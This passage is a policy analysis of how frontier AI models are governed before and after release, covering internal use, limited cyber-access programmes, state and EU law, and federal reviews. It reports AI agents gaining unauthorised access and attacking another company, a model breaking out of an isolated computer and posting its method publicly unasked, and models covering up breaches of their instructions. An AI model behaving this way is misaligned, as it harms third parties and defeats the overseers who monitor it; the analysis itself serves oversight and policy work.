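The first layer applies "during training and deployment", so a company cannot postpone it until release. It also covers what happened in July, since companies are to prevent their models from unintentionally hacking or entering computer systems. On paper, it covers more in-house use than the state laws do, because it applies whether or not that use is extensive.

The commitment is not legally binding, though. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated security agreements with companies, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The word "will" appears just once, in a promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Londono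 (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and considers the document in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In February 2027, outsiders may therefore be able to check whether a company has an auditor, but not whether the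 auditor found that its controls work.

### What companies require of themselves

Companies differ in what makes them review a model before their own staff use it widely. In its 2025 survey, whose results cover OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute asked what safety testing each company required for broad internal deployment. OpenAI pointed to its extra safeguards for models at the "Critical" level and said it had no such model. Another company said it put the same effort into managing risk for internal and external deployment. A third had no formal risk management requirements for internal use.

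A rule like OpenAI's requires extra safeguards only when a model reaches a certain capability level, so a company can use a model just below that level widely in-house without them. A company that applies the same process to internal and external deployment avoids that problem, but it still has to decide when internal use has become broad. Meta plans regular assessments of its in-house models, so it is less likely to forget a review, but the schedule does not guarantee one when a more capable model arrives.

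After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a more concrete rule. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of their written reasoning during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For its more advanced Astra-class models, the requirement extends to all other tool use. Staff can compare a new model with a named one more easily than they can judge whether it has reached a "Critical" level. The rule also applies during tests, when the July incident happened.

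The survey also covered whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. One company said outside testers had finished before, and another said they had finished after much of its workforce already had the model. A third said outside tests came before broad deployment for three risks: situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances), scheming and cyberattack ability. The companies chose these answers from a list, and nobody appears to have checked them. The answers also predate the break-in, so current practice may be different.

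The companies' answers about safeguards also varied. One company said it used filters against misuse in-house. It gave staff access to versions that comply with any request, but only for a limited time and for legitimate research. Another restricted access in the same way and kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Such logs help investigators after an incident, but they can prevent one only if a person or automated monitor checks them in time.

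### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules on internal use: it is often unclear what the rules cover, assessments happen at fixed points while models keep changing, and regulators depend on the company for information. They trace all three to product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that harm comes from customers' use.

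The word "extensively", which neither state law defines, shows how hard the question of coverage can be. Suppose that OpenAI had asked in June 2026 whether its research model was in extensive use. The answer would have depended on what it measured:

- By the number of staff, the answer is no, since only a small number used the model.
- By the amount of activity, it is probably yes. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, spread across several models.
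- By how far the company relied on the model, it is probably no, because this was a research prototype and not a tool for everyday work.
- By purpose, the question might not arise at all, because a company could say that testing a model is not using it.

A company could choose the first measure in good faith and conclude that it had no duty to review a model that went on to attack another company. A definition based on activity would have covered this model, but it would also cover many routine experiments, because AI researchers often run thousands of copies of a model at once. Reviewing each experiment beforehand would slow down all research, including safety research. A better measure might be what the agents could reach, such as shared internal services or the internet. Even that would have failed in July if OpenAI had considered only the permissions it meant to give, because the agents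 gained access it had not granted.

Until a regulator defines "extensively", a developer could state in its published framework which measures of use it applies, and treat a model as extensively used once it meets any one of them. An outside reviewer could then check whether the developer had classified the model correctly.

The proposed federal AIREA would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government evaluation programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. These duties could apply to a company that uses its model only for its own research. But the bill has no means of enforcing them against a company that refuses to take part and keeps its model in-house.

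The events of 2026 also show that quarterly summaries are of little use when a model changes quickly. Agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and OpenAI stopped the tests ten weeks later, on 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face took three days. A summary at the end of June could have mentioned the alert of 27 June only if the people writing it had known about the alert and understood its importance. Companies may not have to submit anything else between summaries, because each decides for itself which changes to a model are substantial.

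Lack of information makes both problems worse. A regulator can usually demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the law covers the company. New York's register helps, though it identifies only developers and not the models they run. The quarterly summaries omit the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to verify the summaries independently. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing a drug.

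The break-in partly contradicts their point that internal use gives outsiders no signals, since Hugging Face detected an intruder and said so publicly. But that signal came from a victim after the damage was done, and the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June became public only after the attack.

Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of the laws, and SB 53 had only just come into force when they wrote, so they show what a company could avoid but not whether any company has done so. Outsiders still cannot easily tell whether developers use the gaps in the laws, because the quarterly summaries are confidential.

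### Proposed remedies and their costs

Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would set out indicators of risk and argue that the model is safe to use. They designed a single format for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code so that a company doesn't have to write three documents, and they suggest that the report can generally cover just the most capable or riskiest model.

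The report is due when the model goes into use, however much it is used, which avoids the word "extensively". The company still has to judge whether a model is "substantially" more capable. Safety teams would also have to write the report at a busy time, when a new model has just arrived and colleagues want to start using it. Some of the contents are sensitive, and Maheshwari and colleagues intend the indicators about threats from the company's own staff mainly for regulators.

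*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, groups the information such reports should contain under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some of it could appear in public documents and some in private reports to regulators. A common list would let a regulator compare companies and notice what one had left out. In the July case, an entry on usage could have shown that a model with few human users was running many agents.

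Disclosure has its own risks, which the paper weighs for each category. For example, a precise account of a model's abilities could help competitors, and a precise account of its safeguards could help someone get past them. Sending the details only to regulators reduces these risks, but other researchers cannot then check the company's reasoning.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations. The July investigation shows a difficulty with relying on companies to invite outsiders. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage future invitations and that this influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that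 pressure, but it might make companies less forthcoming than OpenAI was.

A stricter remedy is a fixed waiting period before employees may use a new model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. If the developer delays only the release, it has longer to use the model while outsiders cannot examine it.

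The US government may already have something similar. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a federal review framework that reportedly includes a 30-day window. During that time, companies would keep submitted models in high-security environments, with detailed access logs and limited access for their own employees. The government has not published the framework, so it is unclear how strict the limit is or which uses it allows.

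Thirty days would be long enough for many tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent about three of those weeks actively evaluating it.

A waiting period is easier to check than extensive use, because an auditor can compare the date the wait began with the first entry in the access log. However, developers train models continuously and save many versions. If every version started a new wait, research would almost stop, but if only the final one did, staff could keep using an earlier version that was nearly as capable. A delay also holds up useful work, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, and puts a company at a disadvantage against rivals that do not have to wait.

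Any waiting period would also have to let the developer test the model, since that is the reason for the wait. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test, so a delay in ordinary use would not have stopped them. The rule would have needed to cover the tests too, by requiring stronger isolation, live monitoring and someone with the authority and duty to stop a run.

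## Limited release to chosen users

In 2019, OpenAI was worried about the risks of GPT-2, so it released a weaker model to the public first and the full one later. In more recent limited releases, developers give their strongest model to a few chosen users while everyone else waits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers OpenAI's worry reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

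A developer planning a limited release has to decide who gets access, how to vet them, what they may do with the model and what to log. It also needs a way to withdraw access and criteria for expanding it. The clearest recent examples come from cybersecurity, where the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company worried that the model might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before giving its staff wide access. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April.

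A later test revealed a problem the review had missed. A simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of an isolated computer and message a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users, so the limited release may have begun before the public heard of the model.

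Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them with little human help. In outside testing, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed on another simulation of industrial control systems.

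Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Another company with the same policy and test results could therefore have released the model to everyone.

Two of Anthropic's own tests compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in the Firefox browser but could seldom turn them into attacks. Mythos Preview did so reliably. The gain was smaller on a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Because both tests started from known flaws, they are better evidence for keeping the model from attackers than for its advantage to defenders, who mostly need to find new flaws.

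Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme that gave chosen organisations access. The programme included 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used automated classifiers to monitor three kinds of activity: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; risky work that is sometimes legitimate, such as developing exploits; and common security tasks that could still cause harm, such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them, because it had few partners and trusted them. For general releases, it planned to block the prohibited uses and much of the risky work.

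Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare sectors. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

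### From 200 organisations to the general public

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use and said its safeguards were now good enough.

The two posts are easier to reconcile if strength and precision are treated as separate requirements. The first post asked for safeguards with both, but Fable 5's were deliberately imprecise. A classifier redirected requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Anthropic accepted that this would also catch harmless questions, and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

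Anthropic based its decision on attempts to get past these safeguards. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually succeed, so it also required all traffic to be kept for 30 days to help it spot and stop attacks.

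The vetted users could move to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. A classification of this release needs two entries, because the model was released widely while the version without cyber safeguards stayed limited.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at the company. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow jailbreak, and argues that the demonstration revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official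 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. The public can use Fable 5.2, while security teams and life scientists must apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

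Anthropic began with organisations it had picked, whereas OpenAI lets people apply. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February and explained that a request to find vulnerabilities "in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. A model that refuses all such requests hinders defenders, so OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for users whose identity it has checked.

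By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for using objective criteria, such as identity checks, rather than deciding case by case who may defend themselves. The company intends to automate the process over time.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access as they stood in May:

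- Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. If a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw, the model declines or offers a safer alternative.
- Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. It will write the attack for use on a test system, but not run it against a live target.
- A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will attack a live target for authorised testing. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable.

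Only the last level is a limited release of a separate model. At the middle level, the model is public, but OpenAI restricts who can use it with weaker safeguards. A reviewer who asks only whether GPT-5.5 is public will miss this restriction.

Applicants describe their organisation and intended use, and someone from the organisation completes an identity check. Under OpenAI's terms for business customers, organisations may give access only to their own staff who need it, and may not share or sell it without written consent. They must report suspected misuse immediately and cover OpenAI's costs if misuse leads to claims by others. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion, without a refund. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, and those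 without one go back to standard access.

OpenAI has applied similar checks to access to its later cyber models. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (McCann, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber is available only in the higher tier of the company's Daybreak defence service.

| Choice | Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
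| Who gets in | Organisations whose software many others depend on | Verified individuals and organisations that do defensive work |
| How the developer checks them | Selection by Anthropic; security requirements | Application, identity check, stronger login protection |
| Permitted use | Cybersecurity only | Authorised defensive work; more at higher levels |
| Monitoring | Classifiers flag misuse but do not block it | Classifiers block less than for ordinary users; misuse monitoring |
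| Withdrawal | Anthropic can switch off the hosted model | OpenAI can suspend a customer or return a member to standard access |
| Condition for wider access | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | Better verification, limits on use and monitoring |

### What a small audience changes in law

The state laws treat a limited release much like a public launch. In California, a model counts as deployed once one outside customer gets access, so the transparency report is due by then. The New York and Illinois acts use the same test for deployment.

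If its training passed the compute threshold, Mythos Preview therefore counted as deployed in California by 7 April at the latest. Anthropic published the model's system card that day, the first time it had done so for a model it was not making generally available. Access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, but if the pilot users mainly used the model for their own work, the report was due earlier, when the first of them got access. Someone checking the classification should ask for the pilot agreements and the first login dates.

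The EU does not relax its rules for a small audience. For the most capable models, one business customer in the Union can be enough to trigger the detailed report required by the Code of Practice. The Code lists staged access, such as opening an API only to vetted users at first, among possible safety measures. A signatory can use a limited release as evidence that it has reduced a risk, but it must still assess that risk.

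Under EU law, where the customers are matters more than how many there are. A developer that admits only American firms and excludes their European staff from the trial may not have placed the model on the Union market. Excluding those staff takes some care with multinational partners, whose security teams often work in several countries.

The June order depended on who the users were, and it applied equally to a few vetted organisations and to the general public. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A programme that vets organisations may not have this information about their employees.

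Most of the lighter treatment of limited releases comes from company policy. Anthropic did not block risky requests from its partners, and it moved its tests of political bias and users' wellbeing to an appendix because so few people would use the model. Meta has promised preparedness reports, but not for limited deployments. California law would still require a report from Meta if outsiders used a frontier model for real work.

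### How much time and safety a small audience buys

Anthropic restricted the release mainly to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The 10,000 flaws found suggest that partners used the time well, but the figure does not show how many were repaired, and Anthropic identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. It is also unclear how many of these flaws a public model would have found, because there is no comparison.

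The head start was also short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Project Glasswing began. By early May, testing suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). GPT-5.5 had safeguards against such use, so attackers did not simply gain an equivalent tool. Still, a company that limits a model's release can delay public access to a capability only until a competitor offers it.

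A small audience also makes misuse less likely, since it includes fewer people who might intend harm. Any misuse is easier to investigate too, because a developer with 50 partners can telephone each one after a suspicious alert, which is impossible with millions of anonymous accounts.

### Who chooses the winners

A limited release lets a private company decide who gets a valuable tool first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* asks who gets to use the most powerful security AI, and thezvi wonders who the "we" deciding on wider access to Mythos will be. A large bank was among Project Glasswing's launch partners, while its smaller competitors had to wait.

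Anthropic can reply that repairs to widely used software also protect people without access to the model. This is a good argument for admitting the Linux Foundation, whose code runs on other organisations' computers, but a weaker one for admitting a bank that uses the model on its private systems. OpenAI's published criteria are fairer to small defenders, but they also admit many more people, and checking someone's government ID doesn't establish what they intend to do.

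Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system goes into the highest tier required by any of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. An independent body, rather than developers, would certify the tiers, because companies classifying their own systems act quickly but without outside checks, while legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

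This would make favouritism harder, but it could delay urgent repairs while the body reviewed an application. The proposal is also stricter than current practice. It reserves frontier systems for vetted organisations, and better safeguards loosen the conditions only within a tier, so on a plain reading it would not have allowed the public to use Fable 5.

### When vetting fails

Vetting failed on the first day of Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

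Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, so it could still cut the group off, but logs and the power to revoke access are useful only if the developer notices the intruder. The group reportedly still had access when Fortune published its article on 23 April, 16 days after the launch.

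Anthropic had checked its customers, but the group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, not through a Glasswing partner. A record of access to a model should therefore cover contractors and test environments as well as approved customers.

### Harms that a small trial misses

Some problems are too rare to appear among a few users. Anthropic's monitoring caught early versions of Mythos Preview covering up a breach of their instructions in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions. If the true rate were one in a million, a trial of 100,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of showing no cases. The developer would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

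A limited release can also miss problems that the chosen users don't run into, no matter how many users take part. Security engineers rarely ask a model for medical advice or confide in it when they are distressed, so Project Glasswing could provide little evidence of how the model would affect the public.

Developers can make up for some of this with simulated users and tests for particular faults. They can also widen access gradually, as Meta does when it gives a model to a small percentage of a product's users. Access to Fable 5 widened in a much larger step, from about 200 organisations to what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people" within days, although some customers had tried it early. Anthropic did phase access for subscribers, but it did so because computing capacity was limited.

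### Deciding when to widen or stop

Neither company's announcements give a numerical threshold for widening access. Anthropic wanted safeguards that reliably prevent misuse, and OpenAI wants stronger confidence in who is using a model, which systems they target and whether they have permission. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has met such a standard or relaxed it under commercial pressure.

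A developer can make the decision easier to check by writing down the required evidence before the trial begins. For a cyber model, it might widen access only if:

- outside testers have spent an agreed number of hours attacking the safeguards planned for the larger group, without finding a universal jailbreak;
- partners have repaired an agreed share of the most serious flaws, rather than merely found them;
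- staff have investigated all serious alerts within a fixed time;
- the developer has tested the model on the kinds of people and tasks that the trial left out.

The trial should stop or shrink if, for example, an unapproved person uses the model, a partner attacks a system without permission, or monitoring stops working. The plan should name the person who can suspend access and specify what happens to partners who are in the middle of urgent repairs. In June, Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 at short notice because of a suspected fault in the public version's safeguards.

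### How access spreads without a decision

Resale can turn a limited release into a much wider one. Suppose a vetted security firm builds a scanner on the model and sells it to 500 clients. The developer has approved one customer, but 500 unvetted organisations now use the model's abilities. OpenAI's ban on selling access without consent covers this case, and its terms for government users also prohibit building the model into products.

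Enforcing such a ban is harder. An account that suddenly works on code from dozens of unrelated companies is a warning sign, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may know less about who is using its models, and why, when customers reach them through another company's platform. Project Glasswing's partners could also use Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

A limited release can also become a wide one gradually, as the developer approves more users. OpenAI's programme began with a pilot and was admitting thousands within about ten weeks. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If nearly all applicants pass an automated identity check, the check is closer to registration than to selection, and the release is in practice a wide one. Knowing what share of applicants a developer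 rejects, and why, would help a reviewer tell whether a release is still limited.

The state laws do not require a new decision as the programme adds customers, because they require a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act's July text might require one, since it can treat a significant change in deployment as a modification. Until such a rule applies, a developer could cap the number of users each approval covers and repeat its risk assessment before raising the cap.

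Approvals can also carry over to stronger models. Anthropic let everyone with access to Mythos Preview upgrade to Mythos 5, and security teams can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access that includes "future models". Trusted defenders avoid repeated paperwork, but a check that was adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

Exceptions to monitoring can also last longer than intended. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, but eligible security customers who already had an exemption can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2 until a new monitoring system is ready. If one of them misused the model, investigators would have fewer records. An expiry date on each exemption would force the developer to reconsider it even if the new system were late.

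## Wide release and downloadable weights

A developer that opens a model to anyone who accepts the terms can no longer choose its users, so it has to finish most of its checks before anyone signs up. If the model has already had a limited release, some of the paperwork is done, because California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are due when the first outside customer gets access. If the model goes straight from in-house use to a public launch, all the paperwork is due on launch day. Publishing the weights requires even more care because the developer cannot take them back.

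### The transparency report in state law

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. By the time a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its website with:

- the developer's web address and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it.

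An employee could write these basic disclosures in an afternoon, and none of them describes a danger. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, must do more. They must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their published safety framework.

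The amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern in New York from 1 January 2027. A model launched in December 2026 needs only the Californian report, but a substantially modified version released in January must satisfy both laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

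Under SB 53, a developer can put the required information in a longer document, such as the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk for releasing a model. A company can report an alarming test result and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbids it. A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53 and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise not to release a model above a stated score is easier to break than a promise to consider the risks.

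*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why California chose disclosure. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, found no independent means of verification in the law. This lack matters less for a widely released model than for an in-house one, because outside researchers can repeat some of the tests on the public version. They cannot repeat tests run on a version without safeguards, and those tests are often the ones that reveal the most dangerous abilities.

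### What the EU requires at launch

Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

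Only the training summary is for the general public. The technical file must exist at launch, but the AI Office may never ask for it, so an internal reviewer should check that someone has written it.

Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this figure or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission months before launch.

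For these models, signatories of the Code of Practice prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. It describes the model and its behavior, documents the risk assessment and safeguards, and includes reports from outside evaluators. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. This requirement is the main difference from the American report, which can consist of a list of tests and results. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because the model cannot complete a certain kind of cyberattack alone, the AI Office knows that later evidence that it can would undermine the argument.

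The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report first. The public can then use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the full assessment. A company that has not signed the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

### Voluntary federal reviews

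The US federal government now examines some models before release under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary programme for their developers.

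A developer that takes part in the voluntary review gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that a separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order.

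The 30 days come before the limited release, so if the government uses all of them and the trusted partners then test the model for a month, the public waits at least 60 days from submission. A developer that plans no trusted-partner stage cannot tell from this sequence how much notice to give. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the programme if it were poor at hacking.

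The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises two features of the order. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order also contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government turns down cannot tell why.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standards. These centres do not depend on AI developers for funding, and some already have secure facilities and staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Another assessor would add time to a review that is supposed to fit into 30 days, but the federation considers the extra time manageable because the centres already work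 for the Department of Defense.

### How voluntary the reviews are

The administration began to influence releases before the framework was ready. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on 26 June that officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

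The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until after an American review. If a company keeps its launch date, this delay leaves the British testers with less time.

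Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Some of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and outsiders can't check the framework itself. But developers have good reason to treat a request as more than an invitation. The directive that led Anthropic to cut off its customers came ten days after Trump signed the executive order, and OpenAI received a request within about two weeks of that. A release file could describe the review as voluntary in law but expected in practice, and record who made each request, under what authority, and what the company agreed to.

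### Bills that would require approval

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is still a proposal and imposes no duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do much of the checking. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

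At present, a company can launch without federal approval, though it risks the government's displeasure. A licensing law would make such a launch illegal. In return, the company could expect published rules and a decision it might be able to challenge in court, neither of which an informal request provides.

Two other federal proposals differ in what they check and when:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
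- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

A requirement for approval before release would not have covered the in-house models behind the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act's test before internal deployment comes closer to covering such models.

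The FRONTIER Act's text of 22 July also requires a transparency report, which shows how a federal version might differ from California's. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that duties under the bill, H.R. 9925, increase with the developer's size. But the bill has a single list of contents for the transparency report, so even a small frontier developer would have to cover its assessments of catastrophic risk. The list refers to assessments under the developer's safety framework, which only large developers must have, so a small company without a framework could leave that part of its report almost empty.

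The July text would also let a developer postpone publishing its report if the model's first users were under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer would send the report to the Commerce Department at once and publish it when the model reached users without such obligations. This would suit a programme like Project Glasswing, whose developer may not want to announce a new hacking ability before its partners have fixed their software. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation.

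The table separates the rules in force from those that are voluntary or only proposed, as of early December 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Who provides it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Law in force | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | By deployment |
| RAISE Act transparency report | Law from 1 January 2027 | Same pattern as California | By deployment |
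| AI Act documentation | Law in force | Providers of general-purpose models | By placing on the market |
| Model Report | Voluntary code for meeting the AI Act | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | By placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report |
| Review under EO 14409 | Voluntary programme | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
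| MONITOR Act approval | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act tests | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment |
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | Bill; July text since revised | Frontier developers | By deployment, with a delay for confidential ones |

### When wider access calls for a new assessment

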